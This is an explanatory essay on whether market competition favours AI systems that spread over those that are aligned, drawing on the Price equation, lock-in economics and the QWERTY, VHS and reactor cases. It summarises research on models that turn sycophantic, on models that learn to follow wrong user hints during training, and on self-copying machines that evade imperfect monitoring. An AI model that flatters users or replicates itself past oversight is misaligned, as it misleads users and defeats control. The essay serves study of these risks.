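# Do markets select AI systems that spread over AI systems that are aligned?

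## What it means for an AI system to be selected for spreading

AI systems reach the public mostly through markets. A company trains a model, a large set of learned numbers that turns a request into an answer. It builds the model into a product such as a chatbot and competes for users with other companies doing the same. Other firms build software on the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, run and modify.

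Over time, some AI systems gain users and others lose them. Users and companies might keep the systems that serve people best, in which case competition would help make AI safer. Or they might keep whatever is easiest to adopt, most pleasant to use or hardest to leave, and better-behaved systems would then lose market share even though nobody set out to remove them. It is also unclear whether anything could displace a worse system that got ahead early.

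### Spreadability, alignment and selection

Spreadability is how readily an AI system gains users, copies, derivatives (modified versions) or integrations (connections to other software), whatever its other merits. Alignment is how far a system does what its users and the people it affects would want on reflection, including being honest and avoiding harm. For example, a user may enjoy flattery but, on reflection, prefer to have heard the truth.

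Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants are kept and copied more than others. In markets, somebody usually does the choosing, but the outcome may be one that nobody chose. In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) apply the idea to firms and distinguish two forms. In subset selection, the environment only removes members, as when bankruptcies reduce the number of firms in an industry. In generative selection, the survivors also leave imperfect copies, which supply new variation. AI markets have both, since companies withdraw products and developers turn popular open-weight models into new ones. Neither form implies improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen note that selection would still occur if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms.

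A claim about selection has four parts, according to Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*: the unit that gets kept or copied, the arena in which the units compete, the character whose average is at issue, and the measure of success. Here the character is alignment, the arena is a market or a community of developers, and success is growth in use or copies. The unit is less obvious, because several things can spread:

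- a model;
- a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation;
- a product, such as a chatbot app;
- a protocol, meaning a shared set of rules by which programs exchange requests and data.

These do not always go together, since a carefully trained model can spread inside a product whose system prompt makes it pushy. Copying need not be literal. Hodgson and Knudsen count something as a copy if the source helped cause it, it resembles the source, and the information behind the resemblance came from the source. By this definition, a laboratory that imitates the tone of a rival's popular chatbot has copied the tone, even if it never saw the rival's code.

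Several groups select AI systems. Users choose which app to open, software developers choose which model their programs call, and corporate buyers sign contracts for employees who may have had no say. Before any of them sees a new version, the laboratory has chosen it over other candidates.

### Why spread and alignment can part

Some of the harm from an AI system falls on people who neither bought nor sold it. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, treats it as a typical market failure. One of its examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money preventing them.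 Competition adds to the problem, because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. This argument concerns incentives and does not measure how much safety any company has given up.

Many specialists share the worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts placed competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe risks. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. These are opinions, and they only partly fit the externality argument, because users are parties to the transaction and harm to them should affect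 what they buy unless they can't foresee it.

Customers often cannot tell how safe an AI system is. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, but they don't disclose much of this. Even developers don't know everything about their systems' safety, because of what Bengio and colleagues describe as an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world. A buyer can compare two assistants on price, speed and tone in an afternoon, but it is much harder to find out how often each will give unsafe medical advice over the next year.

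The qualities buyers can see may even mislead them. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or validating users' false beliefs, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable ones. Agreeing with false beliefs is a sign of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The experiment establishes that a model's behaviour can be pleasing without being useful. The case for harmful selection also depends on people picking the warmer model, which the experiment does not establish.

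### Why they can also go together

Much of what people want from an aligned system is also what they pay for. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong files is both badly aligned and a bad product, and its owner will soon notice. Bengio and colleagues emphasize market failure, but they also observe that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. Hodgson and Knudsen list a reputation for dishonesty among the ordinary causes of bankruptcy, along with inefficient production and unattractive products. From one well-reported incident, every customer can learn about a fault that few would have found through their own testing.

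This channel works only if customers learn of the failure, trace it to the supplier and have somewhere else to go. Their response also has to benefit the supplier that behaved well more than its competitors. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model in which selection can favour alignment if people direct their support to aligned systems, but not if all competitors share the benefits. Whether markets favour aligned systems therefore probably depends on the type of harm. Spread and alignment should mostly go together when a failure quickly harms the paying customer, but the link should be much weaker when it harms strangers or slowly erodes the user's own judgement.

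### The Price equation

The two sets of reasons pull in opposite directions, and listing more of them will not settle which is stronger. An equation from evolutionary biology makes clear what one would have to measure. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published it in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency, but nothing in it is specific to genes. In the form that Frank (2012) derives in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it reads:

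**change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / mean w**

Here z is a system's alignment, and its average weights each system by its share of use. Fitness, w, is the factor by which a system's use grows from one period to the next, so 1.2 means use grew by 20%. Cov(w, z), the covariance of the two, is positive if better-aligned systems tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. Δz is the change in alignment that developers make between one version and its successor, and E is the average over all systems. Dividing by mean w removes the growth of the whole market, which doesn't by itself change any system's share.

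Average alignment can therefore change because use shifts from some systems to others, which Gardner calls selection, or because the systems themselves change, which Gardner calls transmission.

Take three assistants that start with equal shares.

| Assistant | Alignment (z) | Growth factor (w) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
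| C | 0.5 | 1.4 | 33.3% | 38.9% |

Average alignment starts at 0.70 and mean growth is 1.2. The average of w times z is (0.90 + 0.84 + 0.70) / 3, or about 0.813. Subtracting the product of the two means, 0.84, gives a covariance of about −0.027. Dividing by 1.2 gives about −0.022, so average alignment falls to about 0.678. The average fell because the other assistants grew, although A did not shrink and no assistant became less aligned.

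Suppose that developers improve every successor's alignment by 0.03. The transmission term is the average of w times 0.03, which is 0.036, and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.03. This is larger than the loss from selection, so average alignment rises to about 0.708. An improvement of about 0.022 per period would keep the average constant.

The average also depends on whose product improves. If one developer's product improves by 0.09 and the other two stay the same, the average ends at about 0.703 when the improved product is A's and about 0.713 when it is C's, because more people will be using C.

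Markets select against alignment in a way that leaves people worse off only if two things are true: less aligned systems tend to spread faster (a negative covariance between growth and alignment), and developers' corrections are too weak to offset this. Finding that flattering assistants gain users supports only the first condition. Average alignment could still be falling even if each company's new models are more honest than its old ones, because that is evidence only about correction.

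Δz need not be an improvement, since a developer under commercial pressure may make the next version more flattering. Frank points out that one can apply the equation again inside the transmission term to treat selection at nested levels. This fits AI companies well, because a laboratory selects among candidate versions, and the result appears in the market-level equation as Δz. If the laboratory picks the candidate that test users like best, Δz may reinforce the market's selection instead of correcting it.

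### What the equation leaves open

Some biologists have called the equation empty. Frank quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than the opponent, which is true but unhelpful. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, and had himself called it a mathematical tautology. Gardner replies that it is useful for defining selection, not for predicting its course. That seems right for AI too. With data on use and alignment, an analyst could divide last year's change into its two parts, but next year's growth factors would still be unknown, and a single strong release could reorder them. The analyst would also need to measure alignment, and the evaluation gap makes any such measurement doubtful.

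A negative covariance also doesn't prove that low alignment caused the growth. Hodgson and Knudsen contrast wolverines, which may kill the slowest reindeer, with an avalanche, which kills whichever reindeer are in its path. With only three assistants, a cause unrelated to alignment could easily produce the figures in the table. Perhaps C came preinstalled on a popular phone. Average alignment would still fall, but the remedy would be to change phone contracts rather than users' tastes.

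A bad trait can spread even if nobody prefers it, because selecting for one trait also changes the traits correlated with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a clear case of this in training. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded answers more likely. The prompts included a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. They varied how often the hint was right, then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training.

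The reward did not depend on agreement with the user. But each question had four options, so a hint that was right half the time was better than guessing, and answers that followed it tended to be correct. Soubki and colleagues tracked the drift with the Price equation, and their final estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change. The model had only half a billion parameters, and a training run is not a market. Still, customers who reward speed or friendliness could lower average alignment in the same way, even if none of them wants a less honest assistant.

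### What can keep a leader in front

The growth factors were given in the worked example, but in real markets they may depend on how widely a system is already used. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For instance, outside developers write add-ons for the most popular assistant, and the add-ons attract more users. A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habits by changing supplier. A firm that has tuned its instructions and tests to one model loses engineers' time when it switches, and a private user may lose years of saved conversations.

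Multihoming, which means using several competing suppliers at once, works against both. A company that already sends requests to three models can move work between them without starting over.

Where network effects are strong, switching costs are high and multihoming is rare, a market can reach lock-in, a state in which adopters stay with a technology because of its lead, even if another would serve them better. Lock-in would protect a well-aligned leader as firmly as a misaligned one, but it makes faults less likely to be corrected. Customers who learn of a fault stay anyway, and a developer whose customers cannot easily leave has less commercial reason to fix it. A small early advantage, perhaps an accidental one, could then matter more than anything users learn about the systems later. Economists were debating whether markets really settle on worse technologies in this way long before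 AI assistants existed.

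## Keyboards, video recorders and nuclear reactors: how a worse technology can win

In the 1980s a few economists began to argue that a market can settle on a worse technology and stay with it, even if every buyer chooses sensibly. Their best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) described its history as a case of competition that ended in "the wrong system". In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its rival. The dispute spread to video recorders and nuclear reactors. According to *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013), claims about such lock-in soon featured in antitrust actions, most famously the one against Microsoft.

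Much of the disagreement is about what happened in each case. The argument that a worse technology can win rests on a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer, introduced the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with the example of an island where cars arrive for the first time. Drivers may use either side of the road and don't care which. Some drive on the left and some on the right until one side happens to get well ahead, and then everybody uses that side. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be, and it isn't necessarily the better one. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote the paper, publication took six years and 14 rewrites. Economists usually cite the 1989 journal version.

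In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. R-adopters naturally prefer A and S-adopters prefer B, but both types value a technology more if more people have already adopted it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It can come from a network effect, or from makers improving a technology as they learn how people use it.

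Suppose that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value.

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| S | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

At first, R-adopters take A and S-adopters take B. After 100 arrivals, A might have 55 adopters and B 45. The next S-adopter values A at 13.5 and B at 14.5, and still takes B. But if A has 61 adopters and B has 40, an S-adopter values A at 14.1 and B at 14.0, and takes A. An S-adopter's natural preference for B is worth 2 and each adopter in A's lead is worth 0.1, so an S-adopter is indifferent when A leads by 20 and takes A when it leads by 21. From then on both types take A, and every adoption widens its lead. If B gets 21 ahead instead, both types take B from then on.

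Until one of these points, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R-adopter arrives and down by one whenever an S-adopter does, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. If the two types are equally common, each technology wins half the time, after 441 adoptions on average. Someone who knew every adopter's preference but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the whole market, though not which one.

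The odds change quickly if one type is more common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on simulation models, handles this case with a result that mathematicians call the gambler's ruin. If 55% of arrivals are R-adopters, the probability that A wins is

**1 / (1 + (0.45 / 0.55)²¹) ≈ 98.5%**

So the technology that a modest majority prefers almost always wins, and early luck matters less than the island story suggests. Even if B starts 10 adopters ahead, A still wins about 89% of the time, though this falls to about 18% if B starts 20 ahead.

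These figures depend on how strong the increasing returns are. If each earlier adopter added 0.5 instead of 0.1, a lead of 5 adopters would decide the outcome, and A would win only about 73% of the time. Stronger network effects decide the outcome sooner, so it depends on fewer people's preferences.

Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so each new dam makes the alternatives look better. Arthur shows that when returns diminish, the technology that has fallen behind becomes the more attractive one, so the two share the market and early accidents have no lasting effect. Technologies can also share a market if returns rise for a while and then level off.

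With the numbers in the table, a wrong outcome would do little harm, because A's average value before the network bonus is 9.1 if everyone ends up with it, against 8.9 for B. Arthur's 1989 article has a harsher example, which Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce and criticize in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In it, all adopters are alike and chance plays no part. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and B only 4, but B's value grows faster as more people adopt it. The first adopter takes A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody tries B. If everyone receives the value that goes with the final number of adopters, B would have served them better once there were more than thirty.

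Liebowitz and Margolis object that the example depends on an odd pattern of ignorance. Somebody must know that B is better, or there is no avoidable mistake. Yet the adopters must know only their own immediate payoff, and whoever knows better must fail to profit from it. In a real market, B's owner could sell cheaply to early adopters and recover the loss from later ones, as a landowner might offer low rents to the first firms in a new district. B creates more value in the end, so its owner could afford the larger discount.

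Arthur's model explicitly assumes this away. Nobody owns or prices the technologies, and adopters cannot wait. Arthur suspected that foresight would often make things worse, because a belief about which standard will win can be self-fulfilling. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that informed adopters could all settle on the better technology, and none would then have a reason to leave. That is also true of the worse technology, since nobody gains by switching alone. Foresight therefore helps only if adopters also expect each other to choose the better one.

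### When the harm falls on outsiders

Arthur's model includes only adopters. Suppose that each adoption of A also does 3 units of harm to people who adopt neither technology. An R-adopter who chooses A over B at the outset gains 2 units, which is less than the harm to outsiders. An S-adopter does better with B even before counting the harm. B is therefore better for society whichever type of adopter is choosing.

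No adopter bears the harm of 3, so nobody's choice changes and A still wins 98.5% of the time. But the harm makes A the worse technology. The worse technology's chance of winning therefore rises from 1.5% to 98.5%, and the loss when it wins rises from 0.2 to 2.8 per adopter (8.9 for B against 9.1 minus 3 for A).

Increasing returns make this failure worse, though it can happen without an accident or an early blunder. Without increasing returns, 55% of adopters would take A and the rest B, but with them nearly everyone ends up taking A, including people who naturally prefer B.

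The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis propose doesn't help here either. B's owner can charge adopters for the benefits they receive, but can't charge outsiders for the harm they are spared. Adopters as a group value A slightly more than B, so if both technologies had owners, A's owner could outbid B's. An AI system whose faults mostly hurt people who don't use it would be in A's position.

A government could charge each adopter of A the full 3. At the start, A would then be worth 7 to an R-adopter and B would be worth 8, so everyone would take B. If the charge came when A was already more than 50 ahead, it would change nobody's choice, because a lead that large outweighs both the charge and an S-adopter's natural preference. Arthur likewise argues that, under increasing returns, a small tax or subsidy can decide the outcome early on and achieve nothing later.

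### QWERTY and the Dvorak keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent with two friends in 1867. The machine's typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed if a typist hit the keys in rapid succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, the gun maker, took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

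David stresses that QWERTY's position was still weak at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Inventors had already found ways to build typewriters without typebars, which removed the reason for the layout. The ten letters in the home row of one rival keyboard, the "Ideal", could spell more than 70% of English words.

In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Employers needed machines that matched their typists' training. As they bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave employers more reason to buy it. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer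 QWERTY as an option.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction* gives more weight to a merger. By 1891 Remington claimed that more than 100,000 of its QWERTY machines were in use. In 1893 it joined several other large manufacturers to form the Union Typewriter Company, which adopted the layout as its standard. If the merger was decisive, an agreement among a few sellers settled much of what Arthur's model attributes to the random order in which adopters arrive.

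Either history explains why QWERTY won, but neither shows that it is a bad keyboard. To argue that it was worse, David compared it with the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Apple advertised that layout in the 1980s as 20 to 40% faster. David also cited 1940s US Navy experiments, according to which the gain in efficiency would repay the cost of retraining a group of typists within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) mentions a reported 74% rise in production after Navy typists had some training.

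The Navy results are poor evidence. Dvorak was a naval officer at the time, and the Navy had assigned him to speed up its work, so he had a hand in testing his own invention. The encyclopedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout* adds that he discarded at least two earlier studies, whose results are unknown. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* summarises a further complaint from Liebowitz and Margolis that people who retrain on any layout get faster. A fair test therefore has to give the QWERTY typists extra practice too.

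In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, ran a test under Earle Strong and decided to stay with QWERTY. This study also has problems. *The Dvorak layout is designed to improve*, an encyclopedia text reposted in a forum, reports that it had only ten people in each group. Critics accused the study of favouring QWERTY, and Dvorak's supporters say Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong.

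Later ergonomic research is more useful than either test. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) defends David and Arthur on much of the history, but reports that the ergonomic studies cited in *The Fable of the Keys* found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. In the 1956 test, typists needed about 100 hours of practice on Dvorak to regain their old speed. At a gain of 5%, a typist would have to type for about 2,000 hours to recover that time, which is roughly a year of full-time typing and far longer for someone who types for an hour a day.

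These figures don't quite make the two layouts equal. A 5% gain over a lifetime of typing would be worth having for a beginner, who has nothing to unlearn. QWERTY may therefore be a real case of lock-in to a slightly worse product. But a difference of a few per cent in typing speed is much smaller than the dramatic failure that made the story famous, and even this small difference is disputed. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, count the keyboard's supposed inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article helped to spread.

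There is also some experimental evidence against the general idea that a worse technology can win. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets to test whether people would keep using an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that they found no case of this and concluded that the danger was mostly theoretical. But laboratory participants have not spent years learning a skill that works with only one of the products, which is what kept people using QWERTY.

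### VHS and Betamax

The other standard example is the contest between two formats for home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975. JVC, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Matsushita, developed the rival Video Home System, or VHS. In the usual account, Betamax was the better format, and VHS won because it happened to get ahead. IIASA still describes Betamax as "technologically better".

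Liebowitz and Margolis give a different account, drawing on James Lardner's history of the industry. The two machines were similar. Sony had shared technical details of Betamax with Matsushita and JVC, hoping to agree on a common standard, and when Sony's representatives saw the VHS machine in 1976, they thought it was a copy. The main difference was the cassette. Sony wanted one the size of a paperback book, which held an hour of tape, while JVC chose a larger one that held two hours, enough for a film.

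A slower tape records for longer but gives a worse picture. The bigger VHS cassette held more tape, so it offered more recording time at the same speed. Sony slowed its tape to reach two hours, and within weeks Matsushita did the same to reach four. Later Betamax reached five hours and VHS eight.

The evidence on picture quality doesn't favour Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis quote Klopfenstein's review of the history, which found that the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated VHS better in two tests and Betamax better in one, and reported no difference in a fourth.

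Licensing is another common explanation, but both sides recruited other manufacturers. Zenith, Toshiba and Sanyo sold Betamax machines, while RCA, Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi sold VHS. RCA launched its four-hour machine in the United States in the summer of 1977 for $1,000, and Zenith answered with a price of $996. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that promotion and pricing were closely matched, and that recording time made the difference. Their evidence can't fully separate the two explanations, because recording time also helped attract the partners. RCA had said publicly that a home recorder needed to record for at least two hours, and it asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a whole football game.

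Film rental created a network effect, because shops with limited shelf space preferred to stock the format most of their customers owned, and new buyers preferred the format the shops stocked. But VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch, and by the middle of 1979 it was selling more than twice as many machines. Rental probably did more to widen that lead than to create it. By 1983 Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12%, and a year later every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

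The end of the contest resembles Arthur's model, since one format took nearly the whole market, but the beginning doesn't. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for close to two years, but lost to a later product that did something buyers cared about. Its early sales were small compared with the number of people who had yet to buy a recorder, so it hadn't reached the lead at which, in the model, everyone follows. An early lead protects a product less than the popular story suggests, at least while most customers are still to come and the rival's advantage is easy to see. The choice of format also mattered little to anyone who didn't own a recorder.

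### Which mistakes would justify intervention

Liebowitz and Margolis think the whole literature conflates three different claims. All three describe forms of path dependence, meaning that an early choice affects which options are available later.

- **First-degree path dependence:** the early choice lasts but does no harm. If VHS and Betamax had been equally good, the victory of either would have been an example.
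- **Second-degree path dependence:** the choice turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could have known this when they made it. Betamax might have had some hidden advantage that emerged only after VHS had won.
- **Third-degree path dependence:** people knew, or could have found out, that a better path was available at a cost below its benefits, and they still did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a market failure, so only this form would justify intervention. In a first-degree case there is nothing to repair. In a second-degree case a government would have had no better information than the buyers did. If switching now would cost more than it gained, keeping the current technology is the right decision, even if the original choice was regrettable.

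David's claim about the keyboard is a third-degree claim. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, employers everywhere were passing up an easy profit. Liebowitz and Margolis find this unbelievable, both because of the evidence and because people who would gain from a better path will normally pay someone to bring it about.

That principle is weakest where the harm is spread thinly over outsiders, who are then hard to organise. Liebowitz and Margolis would count the expense of organising them as a real cost, and would deny that the market had failed if that cost exceeded the benefit. This is a sensible test for a proposed policy, which has costs of its own. But it is a very lenient test of whether markets serve people well, because the harm continues even when stopping it would cost too much.

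A market can also fail when nobody knows at the start which technology is best. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which nobody knows at first how good the technologies are. Each trial improves the technology being tried and reveals something about its merits. Individual adopters have little reason to experiment for the benefit of later adopters, so they may settle too early on the wrong technology. A planner who considered later adopters would test the alternatives for longer. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such a failure could be remedied in principle, but they deny that anyone has documented a real case in which a market sustained an error of this kind.

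### Light-water reactors

Cowan had already studied a real case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), asking why light-water reactors dominated the market for power reactors despite their reputation as an inferior technology. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine graphite with a cooling gas.

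In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the US Navy wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine, and it paid for intensive development of light-water designs. Power stations on land do not need such compact reactors, but when electricity companies became interested in nuclear power, light water was the design that American engineers knew best.

Public money and aggressive selling then extended light water's lead. The American government supported early civilian plants at home and promoted American designs in Europe. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices, at a loss. This helped the technology that was already ahead, although Liebowitz and Margolis describe this kind of early inducement as a way for markets to reach the better one. Each order brought more experience, and light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready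 to compete.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and it attributes light water's eventual success largely to factors outside the technology.

The history of nuclear reactors fits Arthur's account of increasing returns better than that of the keyboard or the video recorder. The Navy behaved like an R-adopter with an unusually strong preference who arrived first and bought heavily. Experience with its choice then made that choice more attractive to customers with different needs. The fit isn't perfect, because a military programme is hardly a small random event, and governments rather than ordinary buyers made many of the important decisions.

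That difference also weakens the standard criticism. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, say that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but add that "In nonmarket contexts less is known." *Path dependence* (2011), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, dismisses the QWERTY story but accepts that there is a reasonable case for lock-in in reactors. It still raises the questions that Liebowitz and Margolis would ask, starting with whether the choice was a bad one.

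Light-water reactors had decades of operation and redesign, while most of their rivals had much less. Engineers can estimate what a gas-cooled design would have become with the same investment, but they cannot observe it. Liebowitz and Margolis call arguments that rest on such estimates "hypothetical path dependence" and complain that nobody can prove or refute them. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that light water won because it was best.

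The uncertainty is greatest about safety. Cowan's history shows that light water got ahead for reasons that had little to do with the safety of power stations near towns, but it doesn't show that another design would have caused fewer accidents. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* goes further and argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. To show this, we would need to know how the alternative would have performed in hundreds of plants run by ordinary operators over many years. Departing from the usual light-water design didn't guarantee safety, since the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used graphite to slow its neutrons.

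Of the three cases, only light-water reactors hold up against the criticism, and only as a second-degree case. An early customer with special needs gave one design a lead that lasted after those needs had stopped mattering. To establish a third-degree case, a historian would have to show that decision-makers in the 1950s or 1960s knew, or could have found out, that another design's advantages were worth more than the cost of developing it. Such a mistake could do much more harm with reactors than with keyboards, because a reactor accident hurts many people who had no part in choosing the reactor. Other technologies offer better evidence on how hard it is to reverse a lead once it exists.

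Arthur advises governments to tilt the process towards the better technology at the outset, when a small push still works, but this is also when they know least about which one is better. He suggests that they could pay for the exploration of promising but less popular designs, and concedes that this gets expensive when there are many. For reactors, it would have meant building several designs and running them long enough to compare their costs and accident records before one design had most of the orders.

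## An economic model in which self-copying machines displace useful ones

Arthur's model of competing technologies had no prices, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that owners and prices would usually keep the better technology from losing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), describes a market that has prices, competing firms and buyers with almost perfect information. A worse technology, a machine that copies itself, still wins in this market, and people end up with nothing to consume.

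The paper supplies a formal model, which the economist Tyler Cowen had asked for. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen complained that Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had made the case only in words, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model to include the fact that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them and can write contracts that reward an AI for good work. When a draft by Ely and Szentes appeared later that year, Cowen wrote in a second Marginal Revolution post, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". Ely was still presenting the same results in June 2025, according to the abstract in OxTalks' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025).

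### The machine economy

Each firm in the model runs one machine, which uses electricity to make either new machines or goods for people. A unit of either takes the same resources to make. Each machine lasts one period and then has to be replaced. The supply of electricity is fixed.

The machine's software contains a number, h. The first h units of output go to new machines and the rest to goods. With h = 1, a machine replaces itself once and everything else it makes goes to people. With h = 1.2, it makes 1.2 copies before it makes any goods. Every new machine carries an exact copy of the software. People cannot change h, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug one.

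An example with invented numbers shows why h = 1 is efficient. Suppose machines share 100 units of electricity equally, a machine with e units of electricity makes 4e / (1 + e) units of output, and replacing a machine takes 1 unit of output. With 100 machines, each makes 2 units. Replacements take 100 of the 200 units and people get the other 100, which is the most they can get. People would get about 83 units with 50 machines and 90 with 150. With 300 machines, each makes 1 unit, just enough to replace itself, and people get nothing.

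Ely and Szentes look for a Walrasian equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market when firms and consumers take those prices as given and do the best they can for themselves. Firms can enter freely, so profits are zero. In the example, goods, machines and electricity all cost 1 per unit. A firm pays 1 for its machine and 1 for electricity, and sells a new machine and a unit of goods for a total of 2. In an ordinary economy of this kind, the first welfare theorem guarantees that the equilibrium is efficient.

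An equilibrium may not survive mistakes, so Ely and Szentes borrow a test from biology. Suppose a copying error changes the software on a few machines, too few to affect prices. The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if these mutants never multiply faster than the ordinary machines. An ordinary machine replaces itself exactly once, so stability requires the mutants to have a fitness of no more than 1.

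### When buyers can read the software

If buyers can see h exactly, machines with different software can sell at different prices. Ely and Szentes show that every equilibrium is then efficient. They also prove, in Theorem 1, that some of these equilibria are stable.

At the prices that make them stable, a machine with h above 1 is worth nothing. In the example, a mutant with h = 1.2 uses one unit of electricity to make 1.2 worthless copies and 0.8 units of goods. The electricity costs 1, so a firm would lose 0.2 by running the mutant even if the machine were free. The firm therefore leaves it unplugged, and the mutant dies out.

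Transparency alone would not stop the mutant from spreading. If every machine cost 1 whatever its software, a firm would earn as much from a copy as from a unit of goods, so it would have no reason to give the mutant less electricity. Theorem 1 proves that protective prices exist, but not that a market would reach them.

### When buyers cannot tell machines apart

If nobody can observe h, all machines must sell at the same price. There are then two kinds of equilibrium, the efficient one and one in which machines make only machines. By Theorem 2, only the second is stable.

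The efficient equilibrium fails because a mutant with h = 1.2 gets as much electricity as any other machine. It makes 1.2 copies, each copy does the same, and after ten generations there are about six mutants for each one at the start. The mutant's owner has no reason to object, because the extra copies sell for as much as the goods it would otherwise have made.

In the machine-only equilibrium, which has 300 machines, electricity and machines are free because neither yields anything people want. A mutant set to make more copies cannot spread, because each machine has only enough electricity to make one. A mutant with h = 0.9 makes 0.9 copies, so its line dies out. The lock-in is severe, because even reintroducing a few efficient machines, with h = 1, would not start a recovery. Each would make one copy of itself and have no electricity left to produce goods.

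### Why almost perfect monitoring fails

In the remaining case, buyers see how many machines a machine's producer made, plus a random error of at most a, before they buy the machine. (Ely and Szentes also allow errors without any limit.) Theorem 3 states that the only stable equilibrium is again the one that produces nothing for people, however small a is, so even very accurate monitoring works much less well than transparency.

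An efficient machine makes one copy, so its readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. All machines in the efficient equilibrium have h = 1, so buyers treat any reading in this range as coming from an efficient machine and pay full price. Only a reading above 1 + a gives a mutant away. Suppose that people then destroy all the copies it has made, which is the worst that could happen to it. The mutant's growth factor is the number of copies it makes times the probability that it escapes notice:

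**h × G(1 + a − h)**

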